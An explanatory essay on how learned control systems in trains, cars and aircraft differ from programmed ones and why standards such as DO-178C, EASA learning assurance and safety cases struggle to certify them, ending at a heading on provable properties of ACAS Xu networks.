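# Self-learning control systems in transport: how they differ from programmed control, and the ethical problems they raise

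## What is the difference between a programmed and a learned control system?

A control system turns measurements of a machine's situation into commands to its engine, brakes, steering or rudder. Cars, trains, aircraft and ships have had computerised control systems for decades. For most of that time these were programmed controllers, in which engineers wrote the rules line by line. More recently, learned controllers have spread, in which a training procedure works out the decision rule instead of a person writing it. Engineers supply the procedure with examples of good driving or build a simulator where a program can practise.

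How much a vehicle does without human help is separate from whether its control system is programmed or learned. The Docklands Light Railway in London has run without a driver since 1987, according to the National Engineering Policy Centre's *The journey to an autonomous transport system* (2020), a British survey of automation across road, rail, sea and air. It has done so using rules that people wrote. A car that only helps its driver stay in lane, however, may depend on a learned model of what lane markings look like.

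### The control loop, and a train that has to stop

Programmed and learned controllers both work in a loop. Sensors measure the vehicle and its surroundings, a computer calculates a command, the brakes or motors carry it out, and the sensors measure again. Cruise control, for example, measures the speed, compares it with the speed the driver set, adjusts the throttle, and measures the speed again. Each command affects the next measurement, so an error at one moment can lead to another at the next.

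Suppose a train is travelling at 40 metres per second (144 km/h) towards a point where it must stop. With a steady deceleration b, a train at speed v needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. If b is 0.7 m/s², that distance is 1,600/1.4, or about 1,143 m. A programmer adds the distance the train covers before the brakes take effect, say 80 m for a two-second delay, and a safety margin of perhaps 100 m. The program then applies the brakes when the distance left falls to 1,323 m.

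The European Train Control System (ETCS) is a more elaborate, real example of the same idea. It supervises a train's speed and applies the emergency brake if the driver leaves braking too late. The European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) describes how the onboard computer calculates a "fully deterministic" curve backwards from the stopping point. The computer multiplies the train's nominal braking power by two correction factors, one for the scatter in brake performance on dry rails and one for the loss of grip on wet ones, then adds or subtracts the effect of the slope. In the agency's high-speed example, the two factors together leave a little over 70 per cent of the nominal deceleration, and the train, running downhill at 300 km/h, needs 7,513 m to stop after the first indication to the driver. It covers 750 m of that in nine seconds of driver time and 333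 m in four further seconds.

The learned version uses a neural network to turn four inputs (speed, distance left, gradient and rail adhesion) into a brake command between 0 (off) and 1 (full). The network consists of layers of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum on if it is positive. A small network with two layers of 64 units has 4,545 adjustable numbers. Engineers train it on records of good stops, each pairing the four inputs with the brake command that a skilled driver or a trusted program gave. Training repeatedly adjusts all 4,545 numbers slightly to reduce the total squared difference between the network's commands and the recorded ones.

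Both controllers might stop the train equally well. What an engineer can do with them differs a good deal.

The first difference is that people can read a written rule. Every symbol in it stands for something, and anyone who suspects that the wet-rail allowance is too small can find it and check it. In an example from the agency's document, a three-coach train at 160 km/h needs 2,107 m if the operator has stored its detailed braking data on board, but 2,464 m if the operator enters only a single percentage for its braking power. A reader can trace the extra 357 m to particular entries, including a brake build-up time of 5.02 seconds instead of 3.5. In the network, an allowance for wet rails exists only as a pattern spread over thousands of weights, if it exists at all.

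A programmed rule is also much easier to change than a learned one. Suppose new brake pads raise b from 0.7 to 0.8. The engineer edits one number, and the first term drops to 1,000 m. To make the same change in the network, someone has to gather examples from trains with the new pads, train it again and then retest everything else, because any of the weights may have changed. Gros (2024), in *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles*, similarly points out that developers cannot easily remove the effect of bad examples from a trained network without disturbing the rest of what it learned.

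The formula predicts 1,786 m at 50 m/s even if nobody has ever driven the train that fast. A network whose examples stop at 45 m/s will also produce a command at 50 m/s, and the engineer can run the network to see it, but nothing in the network's structure gives a reason to expect the command to be right. If there are only four inputs, the engineer can take a hundred values of each and check all 100 million combinations. This is impossible for a camera image, which has millions of pixels.

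The written rule also has weaknesses. The European Railway Agency concedes that braking on wet rails is still extremely difficult to model, so the formula uses a factor from standardised field tests instead of a theory of adhesion. A learned controller with enough data might detect patterns that this factor leaves out. The general case for learning is that it can capture what engineers are unable to write down.

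Programmed and learned control are often combined. In *Smart Train Operation Algorithms based on Expert Knowledge and Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2020) built a learned controller for Beijing's Yizhuang metro line. It takes in the train's position and speed and outputs any acceleration between −1 and +1 m/s². They added a hand-written formula for the highest safe speed as the train approaches a lower speed limit. When the train reaches that speed, it brakes fully, regardless of the network's output. If the limit ahead is zero, the formula is essentially the braking distance, v²/(2b), solved for speed instead of distance. In their simulations, the combination used less energy than expert human drivers and an earlier automatic controller. They tested it on field data from the line, not on a moving train.

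### Three ways to learn

In supervised learning, each training example comes with the right answer. A perception system, for example, learns from thousands of images in which people have marked the pedestrians, and training reduces a measure of error between the network's answers and theirs. Engineers choose that measure, so a learned controller still contains something people wrote, but it is the standard for scoring answers rather than the rule that produces them.

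Imitation learning applies the same method to driving, where each example pairs a situation with what a human driver did in it. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea from ALVINN, an early neural network that mapped images of the road to steering commands, to PilotNet, a later and larger network that learned from human demonstrations and controlled a car on real roads. Researchers met two difficulties. The first was that the same view of a junction calls for different steering depending on whether the car is to turn left or go straight on, so they added the route instruction as an input. The second comes from the control loop and is harder to fix. Good drivers rarely drift towards the kerb, so their recordings contain few examples of how to recover. Once the learned controller strays a little, it meets situations that are rare in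 its training data, makes a larger error, and strays further. One remedy, used in ChauffeurNet, was to add artificially disturbed driving to the examples so that the network could learn to recover.

A control system that learns by imitating drivers can also copy their poor habits. *Algorithmic Energy Management in Constrained Railway Traction Networks* (2026), a review of energy-saving train control, lists this risk among the open questions for learned control on railways.

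Reinforcement learning does not need a driver to imitate. The program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical score from a reward function. Training then makes the actions that led to high totals more likely. The Beijing controller learned this way, and its reward function shows how much depends on the person who writes it. Zhou and colleagues based the reward on energy, which they computed from the size of the acceleration in either direction, so braking at a given speed counts as using as much energy as accelerating equally hard. Under this reward alone, a train that never left the station would score very well. Their hand-written rules for safety, punctuality and comfort make up for what the reward leaves out.

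Imitation learning and reinforcement learning are the two most prominent methods for learning the whole driving task, according to *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026), and developers increasingly combine them. Guan and colleagues consider reinforcement learning most useful as a supplement, which lets the controller practise interacting with other traffic and recovering from its own mistakes.

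### How much of the loop is learned

A controller can be partly learned and partly programmed. In the classic modular design, separate programs handle perception (what is around the vehicle), prediction (what others nearby will do), planning (what path to take) and control (how to steer along it). Developers can use learning for perception alone and write the rest by hand, or use it for planning as well. They can also train a single network to go from sensor input to steering, which is the original meaning of "end-to-end".

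In a modular design, each part has a clear job, and when something goes wrong engineers can usually tell where. Guan and colleagues locate the weakness of these designs in the connections between parts. A perception module may score well on a detection test that has little to do with safe planning, and the planner never receives whatever the module leaves out of its summary. When engineers train the parts together, they can use errors in the final driving to correct the perception module too. Many systems now called end-to-end still have recognisable parts inside, and Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, the American robotaxi company, says that the phrase describes a way of training and not an architecture.

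According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one learned component in its cars fuses camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data for quick reactions. Another, trained with Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. A third uses both outputs to generate the car's path. Training signals pass back through all three components, and the system also learns by reinforcement in a simulator. A separate layer then checks each proposed path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues against designs that go straight from pixels to steering, because nobody can easily see how they reach a decision, and presents this checking layer as the solution. The layer enforces limits from physics and traffic law, which people can write down. But Waymo also calls it "AI-based"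 and says it draws on reinforcement learning, so it is not purely programmed.

Tesla and the British company Wayve present themselves as closer to the single-network ideal. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* suggests that the gap is narrower than either side's marketing implies, citing a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's own diagram. The article also reports why Tesla abandoned its modular code. Ashok Elluswamy, the company's head of AI, said the modular approach had been much easier to debug, but "codifying human values was really difficult".

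On the railways, most of the control loop is still programmed. The German project AutomatedTrain aimed to move empty trains between depot and platform without a driver. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2025), the onboard computer divides the space ahead into zones with a predefined reaction for each: sound the horn, brake normally, or make an emergency stop. It also calculates the braking distance to any object it detects. The project planned no safety-relevant functions based on machine learning. The train does not distinguish a person from a fallen branch and reacts to every object on the track in the same way, partly because that makes approval simpler.

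By September 2026 a converted Siemens train had run driverless at up to 40 km/h at the Wegberg-Wildenrath test centre, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026), the project's exhibition handbook. Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation* described the result as a demonstration on an open rail network (GoA4 is the grade of automation that needs no staff on board). The project's second train, in Stuttgart, was not authorised to run driverless on the public network, so a qualified driver drove it there while the obstacle detection ran passively (Digitale Schiene Deutschland, 2026).

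Another German project appears to take the opposite view. *Safe.trAIn* (Reinel, Beier and colleagues, 2025) states that conventional automation is insufficient for the perception that driverless trains need, and that no established standards yet exist for the learned kind. The two positions are fairly easy to reconcile because the projects dealt with different services. AutomatedTrain covered slow, empty trains on routes without level crossings, where stopping for everything causes little disruption. Safe.trAIn was aimed at regional passenger services, where a train that braked for every harmless object, such as a plastic bag, would be of little use. For now, learned perception is being introduced as an aid to human drivers. A follow-up project, described in DLR's *RemODtrAIn project launch*, is developing AI obstacle detection to support people who drive trains remotely in depots, and Siemens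 schedules its vehicle tests for 2028.

Fly-by-wire software, which turns a pilot's stick movements into movements of the aircraft's control surfaces, is programmed. The National Engineering Policy Centre lists it with cruise control and automatic train doors as technology in which the same inputs always give the same outputs. In January 2020, Airbus reported an automated take-off guided by cameras, and interpreting camera images is the sort of perception task at which learning does best. The same survey's examples at sea include an uncrewed vessel that crossed from Britain to Belgium in 2019, controlled from an operations centre in the UK, and a Finnish ship that made a partly autonomous voyage, during which its master could hand over to a remote operator. Those trials are several years old, and they show more about who was in command than about whether the ships' rules were programmed or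 learned.

### Deterministic, but hard to foresee

Programmed and learned controllers differ in where their instructions come from, but both are algorithms, even though newspapers sometimes contrast "algorithms" with "AI". A trained network is a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions, and a computer executes it as literally as it executes the braking formula.

A more consequential mix-up is between learning and randomness. In an interview with the Royal Academy of Engineering, the systems engineer David Short divides AI into deterministic systems, which have an exact relationship between input and output, and "non-deterministic (i.e. self-learning)" ones. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) likewise warns that learned systems may respond differently to the same sensor inputs, and that their code may rewrite itself after certification.

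Many learned controllers do not keep learning in service. Training changes a model's weights, but once training stops and the weights are fixed, the model is an ordinary mathematical function. It will normally give the same brake command for the same four numbers, at any time and on every train in the fleet. Under Waymo's published procedure, for example, engineers turn poor driving into new training data, test the retrained version in simulation, and release it only after a safety review. Some controllers do go on learning after they enter service, so their responses to the same inputs can change, but that is a design choice and not a property of all learned control.

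A learned system can sometimes give different outputs for identical input. Some models pick at random among several plausible outputs, and parallel processors can add numbers in a varying order, which causes tiny rounding differences. Programmed software can also vary from run to run. But I suspect that people who speak of "the same input" more often mean the same street. The network's input from that street is never identical, because the light shifts or a cyclist stands half a metre further left, and several million pixel values change.

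The two institutions have a valid concern, but it is better described as poor predictability. A deterministic system can be very hard to predict. For example, nobody can tell what the functions that scramble passwords for storage will produce without running them, even though they are fully deterministic. Learned controllers are usually much more predictable than that, but their designers also often have to run them to find out what they will do. Determinism is still useful after an accident, because investigators who have the recorded inputs and the exact version of the model can normally reproduce the fatal command. But they may be unable to say why nobody foresaw it, or what other situations would produce the same command.

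### The question from the 2018 seminar

In 2018 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers and the Institution of Railway Signal Engineers held a joint seminar on ethics in transport engineering. The magazine *Rail Engineer* reported that deterministic software does what its programmer told it to do, whereas the behaviour of AI software "can never be completely foreseen, but only taught". The report also concluded that AI must never take the final decision where safety is at stake. In *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*, Albrecht, Braun and colleagues later argued similarly about ships and underwater vehicles, saying that anyone who wants a machine to find its own solutions in unknown surroundings has to accept that they cannot fully predict what it will do.

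Nobody can tell exactly how a human driver will react either, Short says in his interview, yet training and licensing give society enough confidence to let people drive. A driving test can be brief, though, because examiners can assume a great deal that human beings share. The International Transport Forum observes that AI systems reach decisions by fundamentally different processes, so a learned controller that passes the same test has given weaker evidence about everything the test left out.

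The seminar's best example was a driverless car waiting at a T-junction to join a busy main road where traffic has slowed to a crawl. Human drivers ahead of it edge forward until somebody lets them in. Unless the car does the same, it may wait for hours, but edging forward somewhat raises the risk of a collision, including for other people. In a programmed car, an engineer has to write a rule that specifies a distance and speed for edging forward, and a regulator can read those numbers and object to them. A car that learned from recordings of local drivers will edge forward because they did, about as far and as boldly, without anyone at the company having decided that this was acceptable. The seminar considered whether the designer, programmer, tester or salesperson would be to blame if such a car made a mistake because of how it learned.

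## Why do the usual ways of proving software safe not work on a learned controller?

If engineers have written the rule for edging into traffic, a regulator can read it and compare it with what the car does. The standards for safety-critical software all rely on this kind of comparison. The standard for aircraft is DO-178C (published in Europe as ED-12C), which an international committee completed in 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept it. A developer who follows it can show which lines of code meet each requirement and which tests checked them.

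### From hazard to test

Engineers start work on an aircraft function with a hazard analysis, in which they assess how much harm a failure could do. The severity of that harm determines the software's assurance level, which sets how much checking the software needs.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | Every statement, every decision, and each condition within a decision |
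| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Every statement and every decision |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No set amount |
| E | None | DO-178C sets no objectives |

Suppose that the developers of the train's braking rule had followed DO-178C. The hazard is that the train runs past its stopping point. From this they derive a written requirement that the controller shall command full braking when the distance left is no more than v²/(2b) + 2v + 100 metres, where 2v allows for the two-second brake delay. In the design step they break this into smaller requirements, perhaps one for reading the speed and another for calculating the distance. Programmers then write code for each. Reviewers check for what engineers call traceability, which means that every requirement has code and every piece of code has a requirement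 that explains why it is there.

Testers base their tests on the requirements, not the code. At 40 m/s, as before, the rule should start braking at about 1,323 m, so a tester checks that the train is still running freely at 1,330 m and is braking at 1,320 m. Testers also enter impossible values, such as a negative speed.

Finally, the developers measure structural coverage, meaning how much of the code the tests ran, largely to find behaviour that no requirement calls for. A line that never ran points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or code that should not be there. At level A, the developers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the train brakes when it is too close to the stopping point or over the speed limit, three tests are enough: one with neither condition true, and one with each true alone.

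Railways and car makers work in much the same way. The European rail software standard, EN 50716, grades software up to safety integrity level 4, and ISO 26262 for road vehicles uses a scale from A to D, with D the strictest.

### The same steps with a neural network

A learned controller is hard to prove safe mainly because its logic comes from correlations in data and not from requirements that people wrote. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, give this explanation in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* and point out that a trained model's outputs are "neither random nor unpredictable". EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of a European standards group working on AI in aviation, describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", but this doesn't explain why a frozen model, which is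 normally deterministic, is also hard to prove safe.

Of the usual methods, hazard analysis carries over best to a learned controller. An overrun is equally dangerous whichever controller causes it, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expect safety assessment at the level of the whole system to stay largely as it is. But a learned controller adds to the list of possible causes. Engineers conventionally look for parts that break and for mistakes in code. A network can command too little braking even when every part works and every line of code is correct, because its training produced a poor response to that situation.

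The problem becomes serious when engineers try to write detailed requirements. They can still state the top-level braking requirement for the small network with four inputs. For a camera system, they might write that it shall detect every person on the track within 200 m, but nobody can break that down into statements about pixels. Developers instead define "person" with thousands of labelled pictures. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the intended behaviour emerges implicitly from training rather than from "shall" statements. In practice, the data set becomes the detailed specification, including any labelling mistakes. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, accepts that passing requirements down from system to component may not fully describe how a learned system behaves.

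Reviewers then cannot trace the parts of the controller back to requirements. The braking network has 4,545 weights, and none of them corresponds to a particular requirement. A reviewer who asks why one weight is 0.17 can learn only that training set it to that value. The program that runs the network is short and easy to check, since it mostly multiplies and adds. But reviewers could approve every line and still know nothing about how the train brakes, because the same program might steer a ship if it had different weights.

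Tests also tell the engineer less. When the programmed rule passes at 1,330 m and at 1,320 m, its formula gives good reason to expect the right behaviour at 1,500 m and at 900 m. A network that passes the same two tests could still release the brakes somewhere in between. (For small networks, mathematical verification can check whole ranges of inputs at once.)

Structural coverage fails most completely. Every input passes through every layer, so one test case can produce 100 per cent coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note. In the braking network, each unit has two possible outcomes, because it passes its sum on only if the sum is positive. But all 128 units typically share one line of code, and a single input will almost certainly exercise both outcomes by giving some units positive sums and others negative ones. Perfect coverage takes real work to achieve for a large conventional program,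 but a single test can achieve it for a network, so it is almost no evidence that the network is safe.

Researchers have looked for a substitute for the coverage used in DO-178C. In a 2017 paper on a testing tool called DeepXplore, Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, which counts how many units a set of tests pushes above a chosen threshold. In 2020 Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues found that tests designed to raise this score exposed fewer defects and used inputs that were less natural. Neuron coverage can show that a test set is varied, but it cannot replace the coverage in DO-178C because activating a unit does not correspond to meeting any requirement.

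The model that runs on the vehicle can also differ from the one engineers trained. Training runs on powerful computers, while the onboard computer is small and may store each weight less precisely. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that such differences can slightly change the model's answers unless developers control them rigorously.

Conventional assurance shows that software meets its requirements, but this does not prove the system safe, because the requirements may be wrong. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a programmed function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. The software largely did what Boeing had specified. Investigators could afterwards find the decision to rely on one sensor, ask who had approved it, and have it changed, but with a learned controller there may be no such decision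 to find.

### Learning assurance

EASA proposes checking the learning process because nobody can check the rule it produces. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, defines learning assurance as planned and systematic actions to show that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The trained model must also meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, cope with new data, and stay reliable when inputs vary.

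Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from system requirements to code, and the right side runs up through tests at each level. Learning assurance adds a second V, which makes a W. In the second V, developers set requirements for the learned component, collect and check data, train the model, and verify it. They then convert the model into software for the vehicle and test it there, much as they would any other software. They also have to show that the conversion did not make the model worse.

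Much of the new work concerns data. For the braking network, the developers would have to state the speeds, gradients and rail conditions in which it will operate, and show that the examples cover them. If the trains can reach 50 m/s and the examples stop at 45, the developers can see the gap on paper before anybody runs the train. They must also check that the recorded brake commands are correct, and keep records that lead from the raw data through each training run to the exact version in service. This traceability lets an investigator find out what data a model learned from, but not why it made a particular decision.

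The scheme depends on a description of operating conditions, which is hard to write. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog's summary of EASA's newest concept paper, reports that the agency now treats this description as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers who cannot say which rule produced an output can still say whether it came from conditions they had declared. But according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), a preprint that proposes its own method for defining those conditions, developers had no further guidance on how to do so.

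EASA also wants a quantified limit on how much worse a model might do on new data than on the data its developers used. Such a limit is called a generalisation bound, and a short calculation shows why it matters that the test data are independent. Suppose that engineers test a finished model on n examples that played no part in its training, drawn at random from the conditions it will meet in service. By a standard statistical result, Hoeffding's inequality, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by no more than

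√( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 examples and 99 per cent confidence (δ = 0.01), this comes to 1.5 percentage points. If the model was wrong on 2 per cent of the test examples, the engineers can claim with that confidence that it will be wrong on no more than 3.5 per cent in service.

They cannot make the same calculation with the training examples, because training adjusted the weights to fit those examples. The bound then has to cover every network that training could have produced. If each of the 4,545 weights takes up 32 bits, there are 2 to the power of 145,440 possible networks. In the simplest version of the mathematics, the logarithm of that number, about 101,000, is added to ln(1/δ) in the formula. With 10,000 examples the bound is now over 200 percentage points, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100 percent. The engineers would need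 about 220 million examples to get back to 1.5 points, even for this tiny network. More refined theory gives tighter bounds, but for large networks they are often still too loose to be of much use.

The test examples can also easily lose their independence. If engineers see the results, adjust the model and test it again on the same examples, those examples have begun to influence the training. Even with independent examples, 1.5 points is enormous compared with aviation's usual limit on catastrophic failures of about one in a billion flying hours.

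EASA commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, which Airbus Protect and two French partners carried out. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* announcement describes the project's aim as identifying concrete ways to comply with learning assurance. In the concept paper, EASA concedes that current technology may not be able to meet some of the objectives. Where developers cannot open the "black box" far enough, EASA plans to have them reduce the remaining risk in other ways. I think this admission is sensible, but it means that a developer can follow the process faithfully and still be unable to produce some of the evidence.

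### The Collins cruise-level adviser

The FAA has meanwhile worked through at least one real case. Collins Aerospace, an American avionics company, built a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The conventional algorithm takes a lot of computing, so Collins replaced it with a compact neural network. The function fell under level D because it only gives advice, and the pilot decides whether to follow it.

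According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins first sent the FAA a paper describing the network's design and intended operating conditions, the training data and how the company had gathered it, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The two sides then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. The FAA recorded the agreement in an issue paper, a document it uses to settle novel questions one project at a time. The agreement applies to several FAA equipment standards. The FAA made no concessions for the network being only a small part of a larger system.

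Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that developers can certify learned software under existing processes if they supply good data and analysis. One of the three works for Collins, and their case supports only a narrower conclusion. At level D, DO-178C does not require structural coverage or a review of the code against a detailed design, so Collins never had to take the steps that do not work for a neural network. The network also replaced an algorithm that its engineers could presumably run to find the right answer for as many test inputs as they liked, whereas nobody has such an algorithm for pictures of a railway track.

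The approval still shows that a regulator will accept data records and statistical tests in place of line-by-line tracing when the worst outcome is poor advice to a pilot who can ignore it. Regulators have yet to settle how far they can rely on such evidence as the stakes rise.

### Where aviation's rules stand

EASA will at first accept no learned components at levels A or B because, according to its 2024 concept paper, there is little operating experience and some methods for meeting the hardest objectives do not exist yet. For unsupervised learning, in which the examples come without right answers, it will at first accept only level D. Developers may not avoid these limits by giving the learned part a lower level than the rest of the system.

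The FAA aims to learn from individual projects like the Collins one before it writes general rules, whereas EASA started with general guidance. The FAA also plans to begin with low-risk functions and models that no longer learn in service. The two agencies disagree about what counts as good evidence, too. The FAA worries that the planned international standard concentrates on how developers built a model and doesn't cover the finished product enough. It wants each applicant to set requirements for measurable properties of the model and show that the deployed system meets them. These properties include the model's expected error, how much its output changes when an input changes slightly, and what it does outside its intended conditions.

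The FAA has a point, since a company can keep perfect records of how it trained a bad model. But measurements of the finished model depend on the test data, and only the development records can show that those data were representative and independent, so a regulator needs both kinds of evidence. If the agencies don't agree, Bezzecchi and colleagues expect manufacturers to pay for certification twice, which could make some useful systems too expensive to build.

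The planned standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is late. The joint committee opened a draft for comment on 1 August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). The committee's slides from that month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. A companion report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

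EASA could not wait, because the EU's AI Act obliges it to bring the law's requirements into aviation rules. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal that sets general requirements for trustworthy AI. These cover systems that assist people or work alongside them, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* adds that they apply to supervised and unsupervised learning. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, for *Navigating the Runway*, that it was deliberately limiting how critical the first AI systems could be. According to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a guide from the drone website 120magl, the proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic. If that is the only limit on criticality, the proposal would allow more critical systems than EASA's 2024 position, which also excluded those whose failure could be hazardous.

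Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

On 3 June 2026 the agency also released a third issue of its concept paper, a non-binding proposal, for comment. EASA (2026) describes it as extending the guidance to reinforcement learning and to "advanced automation", in which the person responsible may be remote or absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that, under the proposal, a system that clearly makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, unless its failure would be catastrophic. There is a reasonable case for this, because strict rules that keep a life-saving system out of cockpits also lead to deaths. But the safety benefit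 would probably be estimated from the same kind of data and testing that would be examined less closely at the lower level.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that regulators must certify AI to the same standards as any other aircraft system. This could mean the same level of safety, which EASA also wants, or the same evidence, which no neural network could provide, at least above level D. The association may well accept that neural networks would then be excluded, since it considers systems whose reasoning people cannot follow unsuitable for safety-critical work.

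### Safety cases on road and rail

DO-178C gives developers a list of objectives to meet. In a safety case, the developer instead makes a claim, such as that a shuttle bus is acceptably safe on a certain route, and must argue for it with evidence. This suits learned controllers because the argument can include kinds of evidence that nobody had thought of when the standards were written.

AMLAS, which Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, is a method for building an argument that a learned component is safe. It has six stages, in which developers define the component's role in the system, turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model, gather the data, train the model, verify it, and deploy it. At each stage they fill in a template for part of the argument and attach the evidence. For the data, they have to argue that the examples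 are relevant to the intended use, complete, accurate and balanced. A team building a detector for people on railway tracks, even with a million pictures, would have to explain why those pictures were enough for, say, a child crouching in the rain at dusk. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee behind ED-324 has drawn on AMLAS.

For road vehicles, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which the organisation can issue sooner than a full international standard. It supplements ISO 26262, which deals mainly with faults, and ISO 21448, which deals with danger from systems in which nothing has failed. Car makers that follow ISO/PAS 8800 derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage data sets through their own life cycle, and build an assurance argument that they keep up to date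 after the car goes on sale.

Josh Hunter, John McDermid and Simon Burton introduced a railway method called SACRED in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024), with a proposed driverless light railway in Berlin in mind. They start from the observation that railway safety analysis reflects the ways existing equipment fails, while developers of machine learning usually report average performance. An average can hide a rare kind of situation in which the system does badly every time.

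Suppose a detector is tested on 10,000 pictures of people on the track, 20 of which show somebody in a wheelchair. If it misses all 20 and finds everyone else, it scores 99.8 per cent. The generalisation bound above would not reveal the problem either, because it also concerns the average. SACRED is meant to produce an initial safety case and identify which measurements matter for the particular railway before anyone settles on an overall score. It gives the engineers a reason to look for such groups and report the results for each one separately, though it cannot guarantee that they will think of wheelchairs.

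### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is only as good as the effort that people put into checking its claim. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that escaped fuel had most likely ignited on a hot air duct. The danger had been part of the aircraft's design for decades, and the safety case that BAE Systems completed the year before the accident should have identified it.

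Haddon-Cave found the document full of errors. BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and about 30 per cent "unclassified", and had not made this clear to its customer, the Ministry of Defence. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without checking it properly. These failures stemmed from an assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The people involved set out to document the aircraft's safety when they should have looked for reasons to doubt it.

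The Nimrod was a conventional aircraft, and its engineers could have traced the ducts and pipes by hand. A team assuring a learned controller has fewer ways to discover its own mistakes, so it can more easily fool itself. It can fill thousands of pages with accurate data records, training logs and test scores without asking what the model does in situations missing from the data. Millions of uneventful miles can also encourage the belief that the system is safe anyway.

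Engineers have a professional duty not to claim more than they can show. The American National Society of Professional Engineers, for example, requires objective and truthful public statements in its code of ethics. For the braking network, a truthful statement might be that its error rate was 2 per cent on 10,000 independent examples, all from dry rails and speeds below 45 m/s, and that nobody knows how it brakes in the wet. The railway could use this statement to decide where to use the controller and what to test next, which it could not do with a general assurance of safety, though a manager might find the statement hard to sell. For a similar reason, Haddon-Cave proposed renaming the safety case the "risk case". He also wanted it to be short, easy to understand, and written by people who knew the aircraft.

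## What can be proved mathematically about a learned controller?

A good score on 10,000 test examples doesn't show how a network handles other inputs. For some networks, engineers can prove that the network obeys a stated rule for every input in a range, including untested ones. Researchers have developed many of the methods for such proofs on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It exists both as a table of scores that engineers computed and as neural networks that they trained to imitate the table.

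### A table too big for the aircraft

ACAS Xu works from seven quantities, which include the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the intruder), both aircraft's speeds, and the previous advice. It gives one of five answers: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Engineers built its lookup table by dividing the seven quantities into a grid of 120 million points. A computer then scored each answer at every point, using a model of how encounters unfold. In flight, the system looks up the nearest point and picks the answer with the best score.

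Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning out the grid reduced it to a little over 2 GB, still too much for the computers already certified for aircraft. Newer computers could hold it, but certifying them is slow and expensive, so the team looked for a version under about 120 MB. They first tried decision trees, a simpler kind of learned model. Trees of up to 100 MB gave different advice from the table at more than 6 per cent of grid points. A neural network with about 600,000 adjustable numbers took up 2.4 MB and differed from the table at 2 per cent of points.

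This network was 50 times slower than the table, so Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small ones, each for a particular combination of previous advice and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. In 10 million simulated encounters, the first set of small networks had 1.85 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters, against 1.47 for the table. After the team improved the training, the rate fell to 1.45, slightly below the table's, although the networks reversed the direction of a turn somewhat more often.

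It may be possible to shrink the table without learning. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) describes a compression method that preserves every entry exactly. If the compressed table is small and fast enough for the aircraft, there is much less reason to use a network here.

### What a provable property looks like

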